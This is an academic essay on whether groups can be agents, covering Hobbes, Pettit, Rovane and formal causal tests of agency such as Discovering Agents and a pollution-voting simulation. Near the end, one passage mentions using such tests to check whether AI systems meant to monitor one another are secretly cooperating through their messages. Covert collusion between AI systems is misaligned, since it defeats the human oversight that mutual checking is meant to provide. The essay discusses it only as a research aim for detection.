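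### Whether group beliefs are a fiction

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that a crowd becomes one person when a single man or assembly represents it with the consent of each member, and that its unity comes only from the representative. Even a bridge or a hospital can be a person in this way if an overseer acts in its name. On such a theory, a company's beliefs are a useful fiction, consisting of whatever its representatives say on its behalf.

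When an assembly represents the group, Hobbes lets the majority speak for everyone. But the discursive dilemma shows that the majority may contradict itself. Pettit (2023) therefore lists authorising a voice and constructing one as separate elements of group agency. The members must accept certain words as the group's, as Hobbes said, but they usually also have to work to make them consistent. Once they have done so and act accordingly, Pettit sees no further pretence. The group has states that represent the world and its goals, and it acts on them, whereas a bridge does not act on what its overseer says.

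Another philosopher, Kirk Ludwig, offers a reduction that involves no fiction. According to his multiple-agents account, "the quartet performed the piece" means that there was one performance and that each of the four players was an agent of it. The quartet itself is not a fifth agent. Institutions are more complicated because one person can act as a proxy for others, as when a spokeswoman's signature commits a company, but Ludwig holds that the agents are still all individual people.

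Pettit's answer depends on the attitudes behind the action. The workers' company bought the guard although none of the workers thought it should. Any explanation has to mention that the company had accepted three claims about the danger, the guard and the cost, and that it stuck to their implications. Ludwig can reply that individual attitudes do explain the purchase, because each worker intended to follow the agreed procedure. That is true, but those attitudes are about what the company has accepted. Knowing every worker's opinion of the guard would not be enough to predict whether the company would buy it.

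The reply is compatible with the company's attitudes depending on its workers. *Group Agents and the Phenomenology of Joint Action* describes List and Pettit's position as a middle way, on which a group's attitudes depend entirely on its members' contributions, but in a way too complex to see by looking at the members alone. A person's beliefs depend on the activity of her neurons in much the same way, so if dependence on parts made attitudes unreal, people would have no real attitudes either.

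A more damaging objection is that members may vote tactically. Judge 1 believes that a contract existed, but he also believes that the defendant should go free. If the court derives its verdict from votes on the premises, he can get his way by voting that there was no contract. Only Judge 3 would then vote that there was one, and the court would find for the defendant. What the judges want would predict such a court's decisions better than what the court has accepted. Members have less room for tactics if they must give public reasons and stay consistent with them in later cases. Still, consistent minutes are good evidence of a group agent only if the members follow what the minutes record.

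The same paper on the phenomenology of joint action takes a member's point of view, describing Kira, an administrator whose job is to promote diversity at a university. Her university responds to racist graffiti and a threatened funding cut with a special day of events and small savings in her office. Kira finds this response out of touch with the problem and feels that her daily work has little to do with the values that led her to take the job. The paper contrasts her experience with dancing or cooking together, where people often feel that their own powers have grown. Kira's experience fits the idea that a group can have aims its members don't share, but it is weak evidence that a group agent exists, because a tenant priced out of her neighbourhood can feel just as powerless before the housing market.

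### Agents larger and smaller than a person

The philosopher Carol Rovane holds that an agent, human or otherwise, exists wherever there is a commitment to overall rational unity, which involves resolving contradictions among one's beliefs, accepting what follows from them and ranking one's options consistently. In *Group Agency and Individualism*, Rovane (2014) adds that such unity always takes effort and will. A baby is not yet an agent in her sense, although it has one body and one brain. People achieve unity as they take up projects that demand it, and a project may demand it across a whole life, within part of one, or across several people's lives.

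One of her examples is a philosophy department planning its doctoral programme. If the professors merely vote, and a student asks why she has to take a certain course, they can only tell her how the vote went. To give her a reason, they must pool all their relevant knowledge and work out what it supports as a whole. Thoughts in several heads then form the basis of a single deliberation, as thoughts in one head usually do.

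The professors also have thoughts about their marriages and their research, which play no part in the department's deliberation. Rovane concludes that one human being can contain part of the department and also a separate agent, somewhat smaller than the whole person, that pursues private projects. She does not regard this as a mental disorder, because both agents may be perfectly rational. List and Pettit disagree, since they take every human being to be a natural person and a single agent. Rovane calls their view unstable because it combines real group agents with natural persons.

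Rovane's more radical conclusion faces a problem when the professor must choose between spending the evening on a report for her department and going to her daughter's concert. If she weighs the two against each other and chooses, there seems to be one point of view that takes in both, and it belongs to an agent the size of a person. Rovane could describe the choice as a bargain between two agents who share a body, as flatmates might share a car. That description suits someone who keeps her roles strictly apart, but it seems forced for the many people who count their job, along with their children, among the things they care about.

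Lewis-Martin, who defends the enactive account of groups, objects that Rovane builds too much of the human mind into agency, since plants and amoebae pursue their own survival without beliefs or commitments. He suspects her of the coupling-constitution fallacy, which here means treating thinking as part of agency because the two are causally connected in humans. He also argues that if she means literally that groups have beliefs and commitments, she attributes to them mental capacities they almost certainly lack, and if she means it metaphorically, she needs to explain what the metaphors stand for.

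Rovane has good replies to most of this. She can grant that an amoeba is an agent in some broader sense and say that her subject is agents with whom one can argue. She argues that the norms of rationality define what it is for one agent to be fully rational, so a commitment to meeting them within some boundary marks out one agent. This argument does not infer anything from a causal connection. As for metaphor, she distinguishes a commitment from a disposition by how one treats failure. Someone can be committed to consistency and often fall short, provided that she counts her failures as grounds for criticising herself. A department can literally do the same. If a student shows that two of its requirements conflict, and the department withdraws one for that reason, it has treated the contradiction as its own mistake.

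Lewis-Martin's objection about boundaries is harder to answer. A political party has members who do its work and enthusiasts who persuade their friends to vote for it. Both may feel committed to the party, so commitment does not seem to separate the party's parts from its surroundings. Rovane could say that the parts of a group agent are thoughts and actions, not people. An enthusiast's argument over dinner belongs to the party only if the party has to answer for it, and normally it doesn't. This answer puts the boundary in roughly the right place, but it requires already knowing whose thoughts the party has to answer for. In practice, people settle that with membership lists and job descriptions, a method close to the division of tasks Lewis-Martin himself uses.

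### Markets, traffic and the ambulance

If coherence makes an agent, it might be worth reconsidering whether a market is one. *Is the Invisible Hand an agent?* lists reasons to suspect so: markets resist control, adapt when someone suppresses them, and bring back old outcomes in new forms. When a city caps rents, for example, landlords may begin to charge for furniture or keys, and the cost of a flat gradually rises again, as if the market had found another way to reach its goal.

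Pettit poses a dilemma for anyone who attributes such a pattern to a group agent. If the members' independent attitudes explain the pattern, a group agent adds nothing to the explanation. For example, each landlord may simply want more income and look for a legal way to get it. If they do not explain it, it is a mystery why the pattern should survive a change of circumstances, unless the members are committed to acting on a common voice. Landlords in a cartel might have that commitment, but landlords in an ordinary market do not.

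Pettit applies the same reasoning to rush-hour traffic that happens to block an ambulance. Each of the other drivers is only trying to get home, and that is enough to explain the jam, though to the ambulance driver the traffic may seem determined to stop her. If she turned into an empty side street, no one would follow to block it. But if cars appeared in front of her whichever way she turned, the drivers' separate wishes to get home would no longer be a believable explanation, and one would suspect that they had a plan and that somebody was directing them.

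The word "independent" matters because the attitudes of a party's members also explain what the party does. A party differs from a market in what its members' attitudes are about. The party's first wing changed its vote because of what the party had already decided, whereas a landlord can want more rent without any idea of what "the market" has decided.

A hypothetical betting market is a harder case for the argument than the court, because its verdicts are more consistent. Traders can buy a ticket that pays $1 if interest rates rise this year, one that pays $1 if the government falls, and one that pays $1 if both happen. The first two cost 70 cents each and the third costs 30 cents. These prices are inconsistent when read as probabilities. Each event has a 30 per cent chance of not happening, so the chance that at least one doesn't happen is at most 60 per cent. The chance that both happen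 must therefore be at least 40 per cent, but the third ticket's price implies 30 per cent.

A trader who notices this can sell one ticket of each of the first two kinds for a total of $1.40 and buy one of the third for 30 cents, which leaves her with $1.10. If both events happen, she pays out $2 and collects $1. If only one happens, she pays out $1, and if neither does, she pays nothing. She makes at least 10 cents in every case. As she and others repeat the trade, the price of the third ticket rises and the prices of the first two fall until the contradiction disappears.

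This feedback loop removes inconsistencies from the market's overall judgment, although no trader cares whether it is consistent. Pettit's argument still works, because each trader's independent wish for profit explains the result. Rovane would also deny that the market is an agent, since it has no commitment to coherence. But the example shows that a group's judgments can be consistent without the group being an agent, so consistency alone is no better a sign of agency than integration was. The market has something like beliefs but nothing that functions as a goal. If a company used the prices to decide when to borrow, the goal would be the company's.

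### Groups that cannot talk

Pettit concludes that we can recognise a group as an agent only if we can converse with it. We can ask a political party why it dropped its tax cut, point out that its answer conflicts with its manifesto, and hold it to a promise, but we can't do this with a traffic jam. Yet he also counts ant colonies and beehives as collective agents, and we can't ask either for its reasons. Bees pass information to each other through the waggle dance, but they don't use it to speak on behalf of the hive.

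Pettit's dilemma leaves out the possibility that natural selection can make a group robust even when its members don't know that the group exists. For example, an insect colony can keep its nest at the right temperature in very different weather. Natural selection has shaped how the workers respond to heat and to one another, because colonies whose workers responded badly left fewer descendants. The explanation need not involve commitment to a voice, or attitudes that each insect has independently of the colony.

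Pettit can restrict his conclusion to groups whose members have minds of their own. Evolution has not shaped rush-hour drivers to work together against ambulances, so without a common plan the robustness would be a mystery. The restriction is reasonable for traffic and markets but less secure for large organisations. Lewis-Martin borrows the idea of "goal-blind" members from the philosopher Hans Jonas. These members know their own tasks but not the purpose those tasks serve. People may do such tasks because of habit, pressure from colleagues or fear of losing their jobs, and machines can do many of them. Someone must have arranged the tasks originally, but the arrangement can keep working after its designers have left and nobody remaining can explain it.

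He even counts the rescuers on the beach as a short-lived group agent, since the chain depends on every link and its activity is aimed at saving the swimmer. He thinks List and Pettit demand an arbitrary amount of persistence. But Pettit's doubt is more about whether the rescuers have agreed what to do if the rope breaks or the tide turns than about how long the chain lasts. They might stand in the water all day without agreeing on anything beyond holding on, even though a committee could settle such plans in a single one-hour meeting.

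Insects manage without such agreements partly because their decisions are simpler. A honeybee swarm choosing between two trees has to settle on one, but it doesn't also judge the premises that should determine its choice, so it never faces the court's problem. A group needs rules for keeping its judgments consistent once it makes many that bear on one another, which language allows human groups to do.

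Conversation can also be misleading evidence of belief. A firm's press office may answer every question consistently while its managers ignore what it says, and Block's lookup machine could converse very well without having any beliefs. The case that a group has beliefs and goals of its own is stronger if its stated judgments affect what it does, which one can test by changing the judgments and watching whether the group acts differently. The equivalent test for a colony would be to heat the nest, block the workers' usual way of cooling it, and see whether they find another.

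## Testing for a collective agent by prediction and intervention

An experimenter can test whether an insect colony has the goal of keeping its young cool by heating the nest and blocking the colony's usual method of cooling it. If the colony has that goal, it should find another method. The philosopher Daniel Dennett based an account of agency on predictions like this. Taking the "intentional stance" towards something means treating it as a rational agent, working out what it would believe and want in its position, and predicting that it will act accordingly. Roughly, Dennett counts a system as an agent if the intentional stance is the most useful way to understand it.

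Dennett contrasts the intentional stance with two other ways of making predictions. The physical stance uses the laws of physics and facts about what a thing is made of. The design stance uses knowledge of how a thing is meant to work, which is how most people know when an alarm clock will ring. Someone who knew that a bank wanted to expand abroad might guess its next takeover, which nobody could predict from the physics of its staff.

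### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns the intentional stance into a calculation that compares two descriptions of the same behaviour. A "device" description gives a rule that links inputs to outputs, while an "agent" description gives a goal and assumes the system mostly chooses the best actions for reaching it.

A falling stone is easier to describe as a device than as an agent, because "it wants to reach the ground" does not explain why it falls in a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since its rule and its goal are about equally simple to state. The Go program AlphaGo contains a network that simply reacts to the position on the board. A mechanical description of that network would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short and predicts its moves well.

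Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, then gives the odds that the system is an agent:

$$\frac{P(\text{agent}\mid\text{data})}{P(\text{device}\mid\text{data})}=\frac{P(\text{agent})}{P(\text{device})}\times\frac{P(\text{data}\mid\text{agent})}{P(\text{data}\mid\text{device})}.$$

In an invented example, a naturalist follows a column of ants through ten forks in a path and wonders whether the column as a whole is heading for a pile of seeds. She is doubtful, so she starts with a probability of 0.1 for "agent". If the column is heading for the seeds, she expects it to take the shorter branch at each fork with probability 0.9. If the leader wanders and the others follow, the probability is 0.5. The column takes the shorter branch all ten times. Each fork multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, so the final odds are

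$$\frac{0.1}{0.9}\times 1.8^{10}\approx 39.7,$$

which is a probability of about 0.975. Two wrong turns would have made a large difference. Each would have multiplied the odds by 0.1/0.5, and the naturalist would have ended with a probability of only 0.33.

The result also depends on which device she considers. Scent can build up faster on a short branch because ants that take it return sooner. If ants that merely follow the strongest scent also take the shorter branch nine times in ten, both descriptions predict the choices at the ten forks equally well, and the probability of agency stays at 0.1. A high probability of agency means only that assuming a goal predicted the behaviour better than the rules it was compared with.

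Orseau and colleagues tried their method on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons, giving the two descriptions equal odds at the start. The possible goals were the four balloons. The possible devices chose each move from the previous move and the contents of the cell ahead. When the triangle ran in circles, or turned whenever it met a wall, the method classed it as a device with near certainty. A simple rule for turning predicted its path better than a goal did, although one could say that the triangle wanted to avoid walls.

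When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its path was more than 900 times as probable under the agent description as under the alternative. The method still favoured the agent description when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. In another run, the triangle switched from one balloon to another on the way, and it counted as an agent only if the agent description allowed its goal to change. A political party that replaces one policy with another would need the same allowance.

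### Goals that fit any behaviour

These results look sensible partly because the researchers chose the four goals by hand. In a wider search, some goals would fit any behaviour. For example, if every position on the grid is equally good, then every path is as good as any other, and whatever the triangle does is perfectly rational. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) connect this problem with a classic result about inferring goals from behaviour: a reward of zero for everything is consistent with whatever a system does. They add that a rock could have the goal of rolling down a hill, or of convincing everyone that it is a rock.

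A constant reward does little harm in a Bayesian comparison, because it makes no path more likely than another. A tailor-made goal is a bigger problem. If the goal is to visit exactly the cells that the triangle visited, in the same order, the agent description predicts the whole path. As one remedy, Orseau and colleagues discuss giving a goal a lower prior probability the longer it takes to state. "Reach the blue balloon" is much shorter than a list of 66 cells. The size of the penalty is partly a matter of choice, and in one version they double it for goals so that not everything looks like an agent.

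Past behaviour often cannot distinguish even between simple goals, because different goals can lead to the same actions. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask whether a mouse that runs towards some cheese wants that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. Similarly, a firm that cuts its prices might be seeking profit, market share or survival.

Lack of skill can also make an agent's goal hard to detect, since a weak chess player who loses to a grandmaster is still trying to win. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) therefore models an agent with a given goal at every level of competence, and measures how well the best of these models predicts the behaviour. But Rajcic and Søgaard point out that if there is no cheese in the maze, looking for it is indistinguishable from wandering about. The same would be true of a woman who searches her kitchen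 for keys she left at the office. One could test what she is looking for by putting the keys on the table and seeing whether she stops.

### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) bases its definition of an agent on interventions of this sort. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy, or rule for choosing actions based on what it observes, if its actions had different effects. The paper gives the example of a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. The rock is not an agent under this definition because it would not change if the pipe were wider, although a method that considers only what a system does might class it as one because its size and position are ideal for stopping the water. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit does meet the definition, since it would choose a different price if it learned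 that its customers had become more sensitive to cost.

Their main example is a mouse on ice with one square to its left and one to its right. The mouse chooses a direction, D, and ends up in a position, X. It goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

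$$0.75\times0.9+0.25\times0.1=0.70,$$

and if it chooses left, with probability 0.30. Now suppose that someone changes the ice so that the mouse slips three times out of four. The best choice becomes left, and a mouse that has had time to learn about the new ice will switch.

Kenton and colleagues describe such changes by giving each ordinary variable a "mechanism variable", which determines how that variable depends on its causes. The mechanism of X is the slipperiness of the ice, and the mechanism of D is the mouse's policy. An experimenter changes one mechanism while holding the others fixed, waits until behaviour has settled, and draws an arrow from that mechanism to any other that has changed in response. Here an arrow runs from the slipperiness of the ice to the mouse's policy.

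The experimenter can also find out what the mouse wants for its own sake. If the mouse gets cheese equally often wherever it ends up, it has no reason to care about the ice, so its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. If the experimenter removes all the later effects of getting cheese and the mouse still responds to changes in how often it gets cheese, the cheese itself is the goal.

The opposed thermostats fail this test as a pair, since neither changed its rule when the heater became stronger. In one respect, the test is stricter than List and Pettit's definition. If Pettit's bottle-righting robot had a fixed program and an engineer reversed its motors, it would drive away from every bottle. It would therefore fail the test, although it works well in normal circumstances. Kenton and colleagues accept a similar verdict about a thermostat whose heater someone has turned into a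 cooler. They add that its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. In their view, simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

Over thousands of generations, natural selection might produce insect workers that cope with a new climate, even if no existing colony could do so. Evolution and the colony together would then pass a test that the colony alone would fail. A test of whether a particular colony is an agent must therefore include only changes that the colony can respond to in its own lifetime.

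### From many agents to one

Identifying the agents in a group does not show whether the group is itself an agent, and treating each member as an agent can make the group's behaviour very hard to calculate. Rajcic and Søgaard put a second mouse in the maze. If the mice compete for the cheese, the first mouse's best move depends on the second's plan, which depends on what the second expects the first to do. The standard methods for such problems quickly become impractical as the number of possible decisions grows. A single-agent model that could predict what the whole group will do would save a great deal of computation.

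Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, give exact conditions for when such a model is correct. They regard a group as a collective agent if we can predict its behaviour by treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed. Their account starts from mechanism variables like those in the mouse example. In it, each decision-maker's policy is the mechanism of its decision.

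They then define a rational response. Let S be a decision, s̃ a possible policy for making it, and c̃ the settings of all the other mechanisms. A policy is a best response to a utility function U if no other policy would give a higher expected utility while the other mechanisms stay the same:

$$\tilde s \in \arg\max_{\tilde s'}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tilde s',\,\tilde c}\,[U(V)],$$

where V stands for the ordinary variables in the model. A decision-maker is an agent with utility U if its policy is a best response to every possible setting of the other mechanisms. The definition also allows for other standards of rationality.

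When several agents respond to one another, more than one outcome can be stable. Jørgensen and colleagues illustrate this with a standard puzzle from game theory, in which two people want to spend the evening together, but one prefers the opera and the other football. Whether both go to the opera or both go to the football, neither would gain by changing plans alone. In a third solution, each chooses at random, picking the event they prefer two-thirds of the time.

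If a system's utility is constant, every response is a best response, so anything would count as an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent "non-trivial" only if it behaves differently, given the same inputs, under at least two settings of the other mechanisms. This excludes the rock in the pipe, but it does not exclude constant utilities. A wooden door that sticks in damp climates meets the condition, so with a constant utility it counts as a non-trivial agent. The definition is informative only if one names a goal that some responses would fail to serve.

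The remaining step is causal abstraction, which means replacing a detailed causal model with a simpler one that gives the same answers, including answers about interventions. In the detailed model, each citizen of a country might have her own preferences, while the simple model has only the country. One translation converts outcomes in the detailed model into outcomes in the simple one. Another converts interventions, so that a tax on certain citizens becomes a change in what the country wants. The simple model is a correct abstraction if two routes always lead to the same place:

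$$P_{\text{detailed}}\big(\tau(V)\mid \tilde y\big)=P_{\text{simple}}\big(V^{*}\mid \omega(\tilde y)\big).$$

Here ỹ is an intervention in the detailed model, ω translates interventions, τ translates outcomes, and V* are the variables of the simple model. On the left, we impose the tax on the citizens, calculate what they do, and translate the result. On the right, we translate the tax first and then calculate what the country does. If several equilibria are possible, both sides must give the same full set.

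### An actor and a critic

Actor–critic learning is a small example of a system with a goal, maximising reward, that neither of its parts has. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and its utility depends only on the accuracy of its predictions. The actor chooses the action with the highest prediction, and its utility depends only on how high the critic rates that action.

Suppose that there are two actions and two states. Let s be the probability that a given action leads to state 1, and let r₀ and r₁ be the probabilities of a reward in states 0 and 1. The expected reward for that action is

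$$s\,r_1+(1-s)\,r_0.$$

Suppose action 0 leads to state 1 with probability 0.2, and action 1 leads there with probability 0.8. The probability of a reward is 0.1 in state 0 and 0.6 in state 1. An accurate critic will predict a reward probability of 0.20 for action 0 and 0.50 for action 1, so the actor will choose action 1. If someone swaps the reward probabilities of the two states, the critic will learn to predict 0.50 for action 0 and 0.20 for action 1, and the actor will switch to action 0.

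Freezing the critic's predictions before the swap shows how the parts differ from the whole. The actor would keep choosing action 1, even though action 0 now brings more reward, because it responds only to the predictions. The critic does equally well whether it correctly predicts a small reward or a large one. But when the two are connected normally, the pair always ends up choosing the action that brings the most reward.

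This case had puzzled researchers who use causal diagrams to find out what AI systems have an incentive to influence. According to Kenton and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that a seemingly reasonable diagram, in which only the critic is an agent, implies that the system is not trying to influence the state or the reward. That is plainly wrong in practice. Under the causal test, the system contains two agents. Kenton and colleagues suggested, but did not prove, that a coarser diagram with a single agent would also be accurate.

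Jørgensen and colleagues prove this with a simple model that leaves out the critic and contains only an action, a state and a reward. It gives the same results as the detailed model for every intervention that the translation covers. In the simple model, the decision-maker's policy is always a best response to the reward. The system therefore contains two agents when described in detail and one when described more coarsely, and these counts do not conflict.

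The simple model cannot represent interventions on the critic, however, because it does not contain one. If a saboteur made the critic overrate action 0, the actor would choose that action however little reward it brought. The pair maximises reward only while its parts remain connected in the usual way and the critic can learn. This does not disqualify the pair as an agent, since a person whose memory someone had tampered with might also act against her own goals, but the verdict that the pair is an agent covers only some changes to the system.

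### Why a shared goal is not enough

The actor and the critic act as one agent despite having different goals, but two decision-makers with exactly the same goal can fail to do so. To illustrate one of Jørgensen and colleagues' examples, suppose two coworkers can each use an old program or a new one. Each gets a benefit of 1 if both use the old program, 2 if both use the new one, and nothing if they use different programs, because their files are then incompatible.

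If both people use the old program, neither can improve the outcome by switching alone, so each is giving a best response. A single person in charge of both computers would install the new program on each. The detailed model therefore has two possible outcomes but the single-agent model has only one, so the single-agent model is not a correct abstraction.

If each colleague instead chooses as if the other will adapt to the choice, both will pick the new program, and the pair will behave exactly like one agent. Jørgensen et al. call this "first mover rationality" and conclude that whether a group is a collective agent can depend on the kind of rationality its members use. In practice, one email could have the same effect if each colleague trusted the other to act on it.

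Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their method gets such cases wrong. It assigns decisions to the same agent when they serve the same utility, so it merges a person and a robot that share a goal into one agent, even though the robot cannot directly observe what the person wants. This error matters because agents that share a goal, like the colleagues with the old program or the language models in Riedl's guessing game, may still get stuck where a single agent would not.

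### What unresponsive parts cannot produce

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove a result in the other direction (Proposition 16). If nothing can change the policies of a set of components, those components cannot, under certain conditions, together form a non-trivial agent. The proposition assumes that the simple model is a "strong" abstraction, meaning that every possible setting of its mechanisms corresponds to some intervention in the detailed model. It also assumes that the translation preserves all the information on which the supposed collective agent's decision depends.

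The proof compares any two situations in which the collective agent might behave differently. Because the abstraction is strong, an experimenter could bring about both in the detailed model. The components' policies would be the same in both, so the components would respond to any given input the same way. Because the translation preserves all information about the inputs, the collective agent would also respond the same way. This holds for any two situations, so the collective agent is not a non-trivial agent.

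The condition about information is needed because a coarse description can make a fixed rule look flexible. Suppose a shop's automatic awning opens only in heavy rain, but the record of when it opens classes each day only as wet or dry. If the climate changes so that most rain is heavy, the awning will open on a larger share of wet days. Someone with only this record might think the awning had adapted to the climate, although its rule never changed.

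Under these conditions, the proposition rules out the opposed thermostats, since each has a fixed rule. Whether it rules out insects is less clear. Suppose a worker bee follows the rule "fan your wings when the nest is hot, and if that doesn't cool it, fetch water". Someone who models her behaviour minute by minute will say her rule never changes, while someone who treats a whole afternoon as one decision will say she changed her policy when fanning stopped working. A reader commenting on *Discovering Agents*, an online summary of Kenton and colleagues' work, objects that there is no clear boundary between ordinary variables and mechanisms. Judging by the bee example, this objection seems right, at least for systems that change their behaviour gradually.

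The same difficulty affects teams of language models. A model's trained weights usually stay fixed while it works. If those weights are its mechanism, the model never changes its policy, and the proposition could exclude the whole team even if its members react to what they read. If the mechanism also includes the instructions and messages given to each copy, the copies respond to a great deal and the proposition does not apply. Jørgensen and colleagues hope that such results could help show that AI systems meant to check one another are not secretly working together. That use depends on whether the messages count as part of the mechanism, since secret cooperation would probably involve them.

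### Five countries and a thousand citizens

To apply the theory to larger groups, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens between them. Each country votes on how much pollution, q, to produce. Citizen i of country c has the utility

$$U_{ci}=a_{ci}\,q_c-b_{ci}\,q_c^2-d_{ci}\,Q_W^2,$$

where Q_W is the total pollution of all five countries. A citizen benefits from some pollution at home, presumably because it comes with industry, but loses more and more as the home level and the world total rise. The researchers intervened by lowering the benefit, a, by different amounts for different citizens, as a tax or a campaign might.

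The pollution levels are an equilibrium among all the citizens in the detailed model and among five countries in the simple model. Each country has a utility of the same form as a citizen's, with its own values A, B and D in place of a, b and d.

A neural network learned to translate changes in the citizens' preferences into changes in the countries' preferences. The researchers trained it on 1,000 interventions and tested it on 500 others. Their baseline was the error from always predicting the pollution levels that would have occurred without intervention.

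The tests compared three voting methods. In Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) voting, citizens report their preferences, the country adopts the pollution level that maximises their total utility, and payments give them a reason to be honest. In median voting, the country adopts the middle citizen's choice. Under a "random dictator", one citizen drawn by lot decides for the country. The errors below are averaged over the tests and summed across the five countries.

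| Voting method | Error of the country model | Error of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| VCG | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 |

Compared with the baseline, the country model reduced the error by 95 per cent for VCG voting and about 89 per cent for median voting, but did 9 per cent worse for the random dictator. Jørgensen and colleagues take the good results as a sign that treating the countries as agents captures how they respond to changes in their citizens' preferences.

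The choice of utility guarantees the result for VCG voting. The citizens' utilities add up to a formula of the same form, in which A is the sum of the citizens' values of a, and B and D are the corresponding sums of b and d. A country that maximises this total is therefore an agent of the assumed kind before the network learns anything. The remaining error of 0.062 comes from learning the translation imperfectly. Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge that the single-agent model is exact in this case, and they include the case as a simple baseline.

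Median voting has no such guarantee, so its low error looks more impressive. But the simple model leaves the network a great deal of freedom. In equilibrium, each country's pollution is

$$q_c=\frac{A_c}{2B_c}-\frac{D_c}{B_c}\,Q_W.$$

The researchers estimate D/B separately and hold it fixed, while the network calculates A/B for each country from the changes to all 1,000 citizens. For any five pollution levels, there are five values of A/B that produce exactly those levels. So if a voting method raised pollution whenever citizens wanted less of it, the network could still learn to predict the outcome by outputting values of A/B that represent a country wanting more pollution. A low error shows that pollution depends on the citizens' preferences in a way the network can learn, but it doesn't show that the countries are agents.

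A stricter test would let a country's A/B depend only on changes to its own citizens. The researchers could then change preferences abroad and see whether the country responds to the new world total as its utility predicts. This test would be closer to Kenton's idea of an agent because it would use a goal learned in one set of circumstances to predict behaviour in another.

The failure with the random dictator can also be interpreted in more than one way. Once a citizen has been drawn, the country acts exactly as a rational agent with that citizen's preferences would. The network does badly because the winner of the draw can't be predicted. Since the country takes on the goals of whoever is drawn, it behaves like a different agent in each vote. It is reasonable to conclude that a collective agent needs goals that last from one decision to the next, which the comparison of errors reflects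 only indirectly.

Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept and say they put simplicity ahead of realism. It still shows how one could measure degrees of collective agency, provided that the simple model is constrained enough for its predictions to fail.

### How much depends on the observer

The tests all require someone to choose the variables, the possible goals and the interventions. Abel and colleagues argue that agency is therefore always relative to a "reference frame". They start with the three enactive conditions of individuality, asymmetry and normativity, add adaptivity as a fourth, and argue that each depends on a choice.

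What belongs to an agent depends on where someone draws its boundary, and a person holding a stick can reasonably be counted with or without the stick. Whether the agent is the source of its actions depends on which causes someone chooses to include. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have that goal, unless one adopts a principle that excludes such goals. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change of output counts as adaptation, but not if the rule itself has to change.

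Kenton and colleagues accept a version of this point. If their model of the mouse left out the cheese, their method would classify the mouse's position as its goal. Rajcic and Søgaard go further and conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, because any measure shows only how well a model fits a system.

The answers depend on a frame, but they are not arbitrary. A passenger walking along a train has one speed relative to the train and another relative to the ground, and both are facts. Similarly, once someone has specified the variables and interventions, it is a fact that the actor–critic pair responds as a reward maximiser would and that the two colleagues with the old program do not respond as one person would. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that a measure describes how well a model fits a system, but the observer does not decide whether the model fits.

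Physics has exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another, so people in different frames can agree about what is happening. Abel and colleagues have no such rules for agency, and they acknowledge that they haven't defined a frame precisely or proved their claim formally. They suggest choosing frames by how useful they are for prediction and explanation, as Dennett would. This helps exclude silly frames, but two useful frames can still give different numbers of agents.

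### What the tests leave out

Jørgensen and colleagues call their approach "black-box" because it considers what a group does and ignores its internal states. A well-functioning market is a good test of this approach. Suppose three buyers value a bicycle at £100, £80 and £50, and three sellers would sell one for at least £30, £60 and £90. At a price of £70, the buyers who value it at £100 and £80 trade with the sellers who would accept £30 and £60, for a total gain of £90, the most that any set of trades could achieve.

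Suppose the second seller's cost rises to £90. The price rises to between £80 and £90, and only the buyer with the highest value and the seller with the lowest cost trade. Their gain of £70 is again the largest possible, since a second trade would lose money. The market responds to changes in values and costs just as a single agent trying to maximise total gains would, although each trader considers only her own gain.

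The market therefore counts as a collective agent by the behavioural test, at least for these interventions. Jørgensen and colleagues might accept this, since they mention buyers and sellers among the groups people might see as unified. But the result conflicts with Pettit's argument that positing a group agent adds nothing when the members' independent wishes explain the pattern. It also conflicts with List and Pettit's definition, because no state of the market represents total gains as a goal.

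Other interventions weaken the case for treating the market as a single agent. Suppose that, with the original costs, the city forbids anyone to charge more than £40. Only the cheapest seller will offer a bicycle, and all three buyers will want it. If the buyer who values it at £50 arrives first, she gets it, and the total gain is £20. An agent trying to maximise gains would have given it to the buyer who valued it most, for a gain of £70. So the single-agent model works only while prices can change freely. A company that wanted to get bicycles to the people who valued them most could respond to the cap by asking customers to fill in a form.

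Predictive success across a wide range of interventions is therefore much better evidence of agency than an excellent fit across a narrow range. This breadth is close to what Pettit means by situational robustness, and it provides one way to compare systems without first determining how they work inside. A person pursuing a goal can work around a broken tool, a new law or a change in prices, whereas the bicycle market has only one way of reaching the best outcome.

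Even a wide range of successful predictions would not prove that a system is a single agent. Block's conversation machine could pass any hour-long typed test, and a marionette could pass any test that did not interfere with its strings. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that looking inside a system will reveal its goals directly. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained another program to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. They conclude that very different internal arrangements can serve the same goal.

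That conclusion is plausible, and we would expect it from Pettit's idea of internal robustness. But the experiment is weak evidence about agents, since the networks only sorted points into classes and the program saw only their raw weights. Rajcic and Søgaard also acknowledge that the kind of program they used may explain the failure. A more promising approach is to combine the two kinds of evidence by finding an internal state that seems to represent a goal, changing it, and seeing whether behaviour changes as we would predict from the new goal. In a company, that state might be a written target that managers use to set budgets.

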